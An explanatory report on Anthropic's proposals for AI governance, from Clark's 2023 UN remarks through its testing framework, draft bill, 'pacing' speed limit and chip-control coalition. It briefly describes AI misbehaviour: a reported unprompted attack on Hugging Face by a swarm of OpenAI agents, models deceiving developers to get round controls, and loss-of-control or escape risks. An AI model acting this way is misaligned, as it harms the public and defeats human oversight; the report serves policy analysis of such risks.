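# Anthropic on international AI governance and binding red lines

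## What a global power to stop AI would mean, and what Anthropic told the UN in 2023

Anthropic is an American company that builds the Claude family of AI models. It competes with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others to build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Its leaders have argued publicly since 2023 that private companies should not decide alone how the technology develops. Their proposals have included government testing of new models, a coalition of democracies that controls the supply of advanced chips and, in 2026, a slowdown that countries could verify. The proposals differ greatly in how much power they would give governments, and in whether anyone could use that power against a developer or country that objected.

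Company documents carry more weight than statements by Anthropic's leaders. The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's own published set of rules on the safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. It binds only Anthropic, which wrote the rules and can change them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, publishes long essays on a personal website. They are good evidence of where the company is heading, but they do not commit it to anything. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei and several co-founders signed a July 2026 statement seeking government help with tools for slowing AI development, but their signatures are weaker than a pledge by the company.

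Jack Clark, another co-founder, now leads the Anthropic Institute, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) describes as a business unit of the company. Anthropic said in its announcement that the Institute aims to tell the world what the company learns as it builds frontier systems. It also asked who should be told if recursive self-improvement begins, with AI systems designing and building their own successors, and how the world should govern such systems. The Institute's publications are company research, and their questions and findings are not promises about what Anthropic will train or sell.

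### Four questions about a power to stop

A stopping authority is a body with legal power to halt the training or deployment of an AI system, even against its developer's will. A company that pauses its own training is therefore not a stopping authority, nor is a regulator that can only pressure companies by publishing alarming test results. A red line is a capability, behaviour or use that the parties agree in advance to prohibit, so that crossing it triggers a fixed response. Either can exist without the other. An agency may have the power to stop models and full discretion over when to use it, and states may declare a red line without giving anyone the means to enforce it.

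Proposals for such a power differ on four questions:

- Who decides, one state or an international body? A national regulator can move quickly, but only against developers within its reach. An international body can reach further, once its members agree to let it.
- What can the authority stop, training or deployment? Blocking deployment keeps a model away from customers. The model still exists, and its developer may still be able to use it.
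- What triggers a stop, a fixed red line or a case-by-case judgement? A fixed line is harder to argue with on the day and easier to get wrong in advance.
- Does the decision bind those who have not agreed to it? A national law binds every company in the country, whatever the company thinks of it. A treaty ordinarily binds only the states that join.

The differences show up in a test case where a laboratory in the United States and another in China are each about to train a model that they expect to automate AI research. Who could stop each of them? A power to block the model's release might never be used, because the model would do its most important work inside the laboratory, writing code and running experiments for its successor. Neither country's laws, however strict, would stop the other country's training run, so each government has a reason to let its own laboratory continue.

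### Two proposals for binding limits

The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal to governments, at the United Nations in September 2025. The organisers want states to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. They don't endorse a particular list, but their examples include bans on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI and on developing or deploying systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. They suggest enforcing the red lines through a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that verifies compliance.

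That amounts to a fixed trigger, with power shared between states and an international body. The organisers are vaguer about states that don't join. They cite the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 as proof that middle powers can write binding rules without the largest military powers, but a treaty without the United States and China would stop neither laboratory in the test case. The wording of the self-improvement example also leaves a gap, since a laboratory whose managers approve each step could claim to have the required human authorisation.

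Anthropic is not among the more than 90 organisations that signed. Jason Clinton, its chief information security officer, signed as an individual, and the organisers featured Clinton's name prominently in their launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not sign as organisations either, though individual members of their staff did. Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, signed as an organisation.

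The organisers also see progress in Anthropic's refusal, in early 2026, to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. But those limits are terms of a supplier's contract, and Fortune (2026) reported that safeguards inside the model back them. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the Department could choose another supplier. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Anthropic won a court case in August over the government's blacklisting of the company. The case did not concern anyone's power to halt AI.

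Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which they presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, with a technical body beneath it. Members would ban every training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps that training takes). Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a run could start only after American and Chinese inspectors both approved it in writing at the site, and the technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying capabilities. States outside the agreement would face export controls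 on chips, then sanctions, and possibly other action to disrupt a dangerous project.

The chip rules make the ceiling on training enforceable. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Running at half their peak speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Training at the banned scale would therefore be impractical for a developer who stayed below the chip limit to avoid inspection.

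Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do. They limit computing power instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, but anyone can estimate how many operations the training will take. A fixed limit would become less effective over time because, on the estimate they use, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a permitted training run could produce a model as capable as one that takes nine times as much computing today. They would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, which is probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce.

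This agreement would require both laboratories in the test case to stop. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so training a model meant to automate AI research would almost certainly exceed the ceiling. Scher and colleagues want the halt to come before any such model exists, because afterwards governments would have to control the use of trained models as well as the training of new ones.

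The draft still leaves much to the two governments. Either could veto the technical body's decisions, including, as written, an order to pause its own laboratory. Both must consent to a challenge inspection, which sends inspectors to a suspected secret site. To restrain a determined superpower, the other would have to rely on the fixed ceiling, its own intelligence services and the threat of retaliation.

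The authors concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They also accept that it would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse. They think a 10% chance of human extinction would justify those drawbacks, and they cite Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of civilisation-scale catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk far lower has little reason to accept that trade-off. Still, the draft gives a definite answer to each of the four questions, which makes it a useful standard for judging vaguer proposals.

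### Clark at the Security Council

Clark spoke to the UN Security Council on 18 July 2023, in the Council's first formal meeting on AI, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also briefed the Council. Clark later posted the remarks on a personal website, so they are best read as a co-founder's views, not company policy.

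In *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, Clark argued that AI systems threaten peace and security because they can be misused and are unpredictable. A system that helps people understand biology may also help them build a biological weapon. On unpredictability, Clark compared AI developers to people who build engines without understanding combustion. After a system is released, users discover abilities that its developers did not foresee, and it may also show subtle faults that never appeared in the laboratory.

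Clark then raised a political concern about the small number of companies developing AI. Because they have the computers, data and capital, they seemed likely to keep setting the direction of the technology while competing in the market. He asked the Council to think of AI as a kind of human labour that companies can sell at the speed of a computer. Whoever sells a substitute for labour gains political influence, and Clark thought governments should be realistic about how much. In the introduction to the published text he went further, arguing that even a complete solution to safety might not mean much if power over AI stayed concentrated, because the resulting instability would undo the solution. He acknowledged that some people would find this controversial.

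Clark concluded that "we cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private sector actors". He said governments should come together, build up their own expertise and make the development of powerful AI a shared undertaking. His narrower, concrete request was for states to invest in ways to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, misuse and safety flaws. He said there were no standards or even best practices for testing frontier systems, which left companies knowing far more than the governments that were supposed to hold them to account. The two published versions of his remarks agree in substance, but Clark's own text calls the work on testing "the most useful thing" to do, while the official record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023) has "a useful thing".

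Clark did not ask for a power to halt anything in either version, and he proposed no treaty, licence, international agency or red line. He came closest when he asked who should have access to artificial experts and which kinds we can "allow to be created", but he called these "huge questions" and left them open. He also warned that any failed approach to regulation would begin with grand policy ideas not supported by good measurements.

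Guterres was more willing to start with institutions. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed calls for a new UN body to administer internationally agreed monitoring and governance mechanisms. He named three possible models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, the aviation organisation sets standards and the climate panel assesses research, so the proposal could have meant anything from inspections to a regular scientific report. He was more definite about weapons, announcing that a forthcoming UN policy brief would call for states to conclude, by 2026, a legally binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war. That ban would have been a red line on a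 use of AI. It would not have restricted the training of general-purpose models, and Guterres did not ask for a power to stop such training.

Two delegations came closer to the idea of a halt. Zhang Jun, speaking for China, wanted AI systems tested throughout their life so that humankind would have "the ability to press the pause button at critical moments". He did not say who would have this power, and he also wanted each country to be free to govern AI in a way that suited its own conditions. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister said that states should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence emerged that it posed an existential risk.

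There is a sound argument for Clark's order of work, since a regulator cannot enforce a rule against models that help make biological weapons if nobody can test for that ability, and in 2023 the tests barely existed. This is a weaker reason to postpone deciding who may stop a training run. Scher and colleagues get around the missing tests by counting operations, which is crude but can be done before training begins, when there is no model to evaluate. If governments had done only what Clark asked in 2023, they might have learned what the two laboratories in the test case had built, but they would have gained no new power to stop either one. Anthropic's later proposals on testing would add a power to stop a model's release.

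## Testing models and giving governments power to block them

Anthropic first backed laws that make AI companies disclose what they are doing. In 2025 it supported SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, and in early 2026 it supported SB 315 in Illinois. These laws require developers to publish their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents, but they don't give anyone the power to stop a model. They also required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote that much of its compliance plan had grown out of practices it had followed for years, and that the law would make such practices mandatory for developers of the most powerful systems in California.

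Dario Amodei explained the reasons for starting with disclosure in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear to Anthropic that AI might eventually help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own. Nobody knew what form those risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law could have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Citing Anthropic's experience with its own Responsible Scaling Policy, he wrote that when requirements are fixed, items that turn out to matter very little could easily take up 95% of the compliance effort. Legislatures find it much harder than companies to correct such a list. Disclosure would produce the evidence for a more precise law later. Jack Clark argued similarly at the UN that measurement should come before grand policy ideas.

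By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, which he took as proof that AI models had become tools of strategic importance. He expected biological risks to follow, and perhaps serious risks from AI acting autonomously. He thought disclosure was no longer enough and wanted binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. He saw AI, like cars, aircraft and drugs, as essential to the economy and able to kill many people if designed badly. He therefore wanted to require frontier models to pass technical tests and audits, and said the release of a model that failed should be "blocked or reversed". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted to go further than President Trump's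 executive order on AI by making the tests mandatory.

### The June 2026 framework

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework alongside the essay. The framework, a company document written mainly for the US federal government, is more cautious than the essay about giving governments the power to block models.

The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is ten times the ceiling in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, and crossing it would trigger testing requirements instead of a ban. DeepSeek-V3 would fall below the threshold. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

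Covered developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a summary of the results when releasing a more capable model and a report on their overall risk at least every six months. The report would also have to cover any model used only internally that was substantially riskier than the models on sale.

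Third-party evaluation would supplement the company's own tests. Within six months of enactment, each developer would have to start using at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and state in a published review whether it disagreed with the company's conclusions. Anthropic recognises that companies might look for the most lenient evaluator. To address this, it suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases.

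Developers would also have 15 days to tell the government about a critical safety incident. The term covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Deception doesn't count if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

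Up to this point the framework consists of recommendations. For the power to block models, Anthropic offers only "possible approaches" and says that governments could begin with a lighter version. An agency could act if it found any of four violations:

- The developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently independent or qualified.
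- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The company's or the evaluator's assessment found that the models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards.

The agency could then fine the developer or bar it from deploying more covered models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict access to a model already in use.

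Amodei worries that neither governments nor companies can be trusted with full control of AI, so the framework includes several guards against political abuse. The agency might have to sue for each remedy instead of imposing it directly, with fast or provisional measures available when a catastrophe is imminent. It would have to hold models of equal capability to the same standard, and developers could appeal to the courts. Another option would let the agency act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of risk. That would make it harder for an administration to punish a company it disliked, but it would also prevent the agency from acting on a danger that both the developer and the evaluator had missed.

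The comparison with aviation is only partly accurate. The FAA must certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers, but a developer under the framework would not need approval to release a model. The agency would step in after finding a violation, and none of the listed remedies would halt a training run.

In the essay, Amodei said stricter rules might be necessary, perhaps relatively soon. He wrote that the most powerful systems could come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, threatening humanity and not only public safety. He did not specify the rules, and he thought it would be a mistake to write them before the danger was clearer.

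### The draft bill of October 2026

In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The list omitted automated research, the fourth risk in the framework. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

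The draft would also have overridden some state AI laws. In June, Anthropic had opposed such overrides unless a federal law at least matched the strongest measures in its framework. A company spokesperson nevertheless said the bill represented the framework's proposals.

Supporters of AI regulation were angry. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and said it arguably made stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. The word "imminent" is a large part of the problem, because an evaluator may be able to show that a model could help someone build a weapon but could rarely show that an attack was about to happen.

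Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic would change the draft bill. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said policymakers had wanted to see the framework in legislative form, only a few congressional offices had received the text, and it left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz replied that even so, Anthropic seemed content with a compromise that was now unacceptable. In December, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he had not read the draft and the team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). It is hard to tell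 from this episode how strong a blocking power Anthropic wants, because its staff were asking Congress for less than Amodei was asking for in public.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A month before the leak, Amodei (2026) had already gone beyond the framework in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and he gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet's computers. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so under the June definition OpenAI might not have had to report it.

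Amodei's answer was pacing, which means limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. He said explicitly that this does not mean halting training. The first of the plan's three steps was to place embedded evaluators in every frontier company (the last was coordination with authoritarian governments). The evaluators would be outside assessors, such as staff of the non-profit METR, with ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

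Under the framework, an outside reviewer depends largely on a report that the company writes every six months. An evaluator embedded in the company could learn of a dangerous internal model while it was still in training. Anthropic committed to using embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and it has since begun working with them. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence "advocated similar steps across the industry". Companies could still refuse to take those steps, and he still wanted a law requiring embedded evaluators.

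Evaluators can report a problem but cannot make a company stop. In November, METR published findings that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). Anthropic still decided how to respond.

### The five principles of November 2026

In the second pacing essay, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law. One would let government block "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" that pose an unacceptable risk to the public, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. This passage, which Stanton (2026) quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, departs furthest from the June framework. The same principle would require testing by the government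 or by organisations it licenses. Another would require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or put one to internal use. A third would make embedded evaluators compulsory.

The fourth principle, which Lifland (2026) quoted at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei describes a spectrum from routine work that companies have used AI for over many years, such as writing code to filter data, to a model building its successor with no human intervention or understanding, which he thinks no company should attempt. Between these extremes, he proposes a waiting period before a developer could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. The period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.

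The waiting period restricts one internal use of an existing model. The developer could still sell the model or train the next one with older tools. Any power over training comes from the provision on blocking and from the fifth principle, which concerns the pace of the whole industry. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarised that principle as a set of capability thresholds, with the law blocking the training or deployment of models that reached a threshold without matching gains in safety and security. If legislators fixed the thresholds in advance, they would be red lines in the full sense, but Amodei's proposal is an early outline.

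Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the speed limit as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on improving future models, though safety work can continue. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. These steps set Anthropic back in a close race, but they are voluntary and the company can reverse them.

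Two estimates suggest that the waiting period would delay advanced AI only briefly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates depend on the same group's modelling, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide. Still, both delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. A delay that long would require the agency to use its discretion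 to make the wait many times longer, or the government to block training.

Lifland supports giving the government that power despite "many huge problems", because he thinks companies cannot be trusted to weigh the risks of their own work in the public's interest. He doubts an administrative process can avoid contested judgements, because the science of risk assessment is too immature.

None of this is law yet. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give the government power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now be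 willing to cooperate.

### Do the rules favour large companies?

Critics have long described Anthropic's support for regulation as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. The usual charge is that large companies welcome expensive rules because small competitors cannot afford to follow them. This does not fit these proposals well, because the June framework exempts any developer that earns less than $500 million a year from AI and spends less than $1 billion on research, and the November principles apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The waiting period would most hurt the company with the best model, since its competitors could use the time to catch up.

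Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a different objection, that the company winning the race should not set its pace. He pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX had responded favourably to the September plan. Their support could reflect real alarm, but the leading companies might also welcome a less costly race.

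Amodei replies that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk. He wants the government to set the pace by law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him as writing that states should be free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and that complying with regulation should not protect a company from being sued for harm.

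Those are poor terms for a company trying to entrench itself. The October draft is better evidence for the critics, because it would have narrowed the government's power over the largest developers, including Anthropic. Amodei's November position is tougher on the grounds for blocking and the role of the states, but he took it in an essay, so the next text Anthropic takes to Congress will be a better guide to what the company will accept.

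### The American laboratory and the Chinese one

Under the June framework, the American laboratory in the test case could train its model and use it for AI research. The laboratory would have to mention the model in its risk report, which an evaluator would review. An agency might argue that internal use counts as deployment, since Anthropic sometimes uses the word that way, but the remedies are designed mainly for models that reach customers. The October draft would have given the government no grounds to act until the model posed a threat of an attack or an escape. Only the November principles would let the government block the training run. If the government allowed the run, the laboratory would still have to wait before using the model to build a successor.

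In all three versions, one national government decides, through an agency or its courts, and its authority would cover every American developer above the thresholds. A stop would depend mostly on a judgement about a particular model. The waiting period is the closest to a fixed rule, but it only causes a delay. Anthropic's framework gives the government power over release, while power over training appears so far only in an essay by the company's chief executive.

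The Chinese laboratory could carry on, since an American agency could at most keep its model off the American market. Amodei would like allied democracies to coordinate their rules while each country keeps full authority over its own affairs. For China he relies instead on export controls on chips, blocks on remote access to data centres, and better protection against the theft of American models. These measures might slow the Chinese laboratory down, but they would not give anyone the authority to order it to stop.

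## A coalition of democracies and controls on chips

For countries beyond the reach of American law, Amodei and Anthropic have relied mainly on the idea of a coalition of democracies that controls the supply of advanced chips. Amodei proposed it in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about AI's potential benefits. He saw no strong reason why AI would inherently favour democracy or peace, since it can help either side in a conflict and makes propaganda and surveillance easier. He therefore wanted democracies to be ahead when "powerful AI" arrives, meaning AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks.

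Amodei called this an "entente strategy", after a forthcoming paper from the RAND Corporation, and described it as a current guess. The democracies would secure their supply chain, scale up their AI quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. They would use their lead to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported the coalition. As more countries accepted this deal, the remaining rivals would become isolated and eventually do better by taking it too, which would require them to "give up competing with democracies". Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies keeping the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

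Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civil nuclear technology. That programme also led to the IAEA and its inspections. The entente has no inspectors, and Amodei did not explain how anyone would confirm that a rival had stopped competing.

### What Anthropic asked Washington for

Anthropic's submissions to the US government concentrate on chips. In March 2025, Anthropic (2025) responded to a White House request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. The company expected powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and its requests on export controls were specific:

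- Restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold to China. It was worse than the H100 for initial training but very good at generating text, which later stages of training depend on.
- Require countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting more than 50,000 American chips. They would have to align their export controls with American ones and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.
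- Reduce the number of chips that most countries could buy without a licence.
- Give more money to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls.
- Restrict the export of some model weights.

The licence limit came from the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers. Buyers in the middle tier could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without review. *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic's comments on the rule, warned that smugglers could place repeated orders just below the limit. One such order would be about 100 times the size of the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave uninspected. Anthropic also wanted to let middle-tier countries with secure data centres buy more chips through agreements between governments. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind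 the rule.

In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic welcomed much of the White House's plan but still called for strict export controls. In December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that access to chips and chip-making tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). He opposed selling China H200-class chips and wanted tighter American and allied controls on the tools.

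The company's broadest statement is *2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026 that describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models in 2028. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind and sell widely because they are cheap. To bring about the first future, Anthropic asks policymakers to close loopholes in the chip controls, promote exports of American AI and deter "distillation attacks", in which Chinese laboratories use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and copy their abilities. The paper often refers to democracies, but its requests are mostly about American policy and none would create an international body.

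### The coalition of June 2026

Amodei gave the fullest version of the plan a month later in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules, including the testing of frontier models, so that companies faced compatible standards. They would also defend each other, jointly producing enough drones and cyberdefences to do so, and share the economic benefits of AI, for example by aligning their approval of new drugs. Amodei would require every member to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies, then admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

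The coalition would rest on coordination among sovereign states, with "each nation retaining full ...". If British evaluators judged an American model too dangerous, the British government could keep it off the British market and ask the US government to do more, but the US government could refuse. This clause should make the coalition easier to join, but it also limits the coalition by ruling out an authority above the member states with the power to order a stop.

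Amodei and heads of government discussed a coalition at the G7 summit in Évian that month. According to Business Chief's *Anthropic CEO and Tech Executives Call for US AI Coalition*, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney agreed that the United States should lead it.

### Military power and repression

The argument for the coalition starts from the claim that powerful AI will bring military dominance. Amodei imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million assigned to strategy, 10 million to drone manufacture and so on. A country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

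Nuclear weapons are an obvious objection, since a country that has them can threaten to use them however good its enemy's drones are. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei replied that powerful AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. He was not sure of this, but thought the stakes were too high to rely on deterrence. Chhabra warned in his testimony that China might be far better placed to exploit powerful AI, because its manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's and it can build more than 200 times as many ships. He wanted the United States to prepare its own industry. The claim of dominance is plausible for a lead of several years, but a lead of a few months might disappear while the leader was still building the weapons.

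Anthropic also argues that autocracies would use powerful AI for repression. Dictators have always needed people to watch and punish other people, and AI may remove that need. China already uses facial recognition and mass surveillance of communications in Xinjiang. Amodei largely accepts the main objection, that democratic governments could misuse the same tools. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second on his list of worries, after the Chinese Communist Party, and compares them to an immune system that may attack the body. His coalition would require safeguards against this, but each government would have to police itself.

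### Whether democracies can hold the chips

Chhabra estimated that the best American-designed chips are about four times as capable as China's best, with production probably about 100 times greater. The *2028* paper cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. China lacks the extreme ultraviolet machines, made only by the Dutch company ASML, that are used to produce the most advanced chips.

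Yet the paper puts American models only "at least several months" ahead. Anthropic says this is because Chinese companies get around the controls. Federal prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. The controls don't prevent this because they cover chip sales but not remote access. Distillation narrows the gap further.

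Another explanation is that Chinese researchers have learned to do more with fewer chips. A news article, *Anthropic urges Uncle Sam to kneecap China's AI ambitions before 2028*, accused Anthropic of implying that China cannot innovate, and pointed to DeepSeek's R1 model of early 2025 and to China's progress with its own chips. Anthropic replies to this kind of objection that better algorithms come from running many experiments, which also takes chips, and that the advantage of having more chips will compound as models do more of the research. It adds that executives at leading Chinese laboratories say the chip shortage is one of their main constraints.

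Anthropic treats China's shortages as evidence that the controls work and its successes as evidence that they have loopholes. Both claims may be true, but together they make Anthropic's theory hard to test until the loopholes are closed. If Chinese laboratories lost access to American chips and models and still remained only a few months behind, Anthropic would have overestimated the value of the controls.

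Some critics worry that the controls push China to develop its own chips faster. Anthropic answers that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls began, and that they have still produced little at the frontier. Amodei says China is determined to build its own industry whatever the United States does, so sales would only help it in the meantime. He thinks denying chips can slow China for a few years at most. He would oppose sales even if powerful AI were much further away, but the controls can protect a lead at the critical time only if powerful AI arrives soon. They also depend on political will in Washington, and in January 2026 Amodei complained that American policymakers had largely rejected both chip controls and modest regulation of AI.

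### What a lead would buy

In the same essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if the democracies stopped, the autocracies would continue, and that nobody could enforce an agreement. In his view, denying the autocracies chips would give the democracies a buffer of time to "spend" on building AI more carefully.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads an AI safety group at MIT, had already attacked the entente as a "suicide race". In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) argued that if the West pursued the strategy, China would almost certainly race too and both would neglect safety. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans, to arrive before anyone knows how to control it. He therefore thinks both sides would lose if either one built AGI,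 whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

Tegmark would have each country set its own binding safety standards. Companies could sell AI tools that met them, but AGI would not be allowed until its developers gave quantitative evidence of safety, as the makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors must. For technology this dangerous, the standards would cover development as well as deployment. Tegmark told a commenter that this could begin without an agreement between the United States and China, because neither government wants one of its own companies to build a machine that takes away its power. Once both had acted at home, they would have a reason to cooperate to stop everyone else from building one.

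The *2028* paper contains an answer to Tegmark, though it does not mention him. Anthropic thinks a close race makes companies rush out models and governments avoid regulation, so a comfortable lead should make caution easier. This is reasonable if the leader does slow down. Tegmark attacked the 2024 entente's call to scale quickly, and the buffer in the January 2026 essay partly meets that criticism.

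However, a country loses whatever part of its lead it uses for safety work. One that uses 12 months of an 18-month lead this way has six months left for military superiority and bargaining. The extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk would use up most or all of the lead that Anthropic hopes to gain by 2028.

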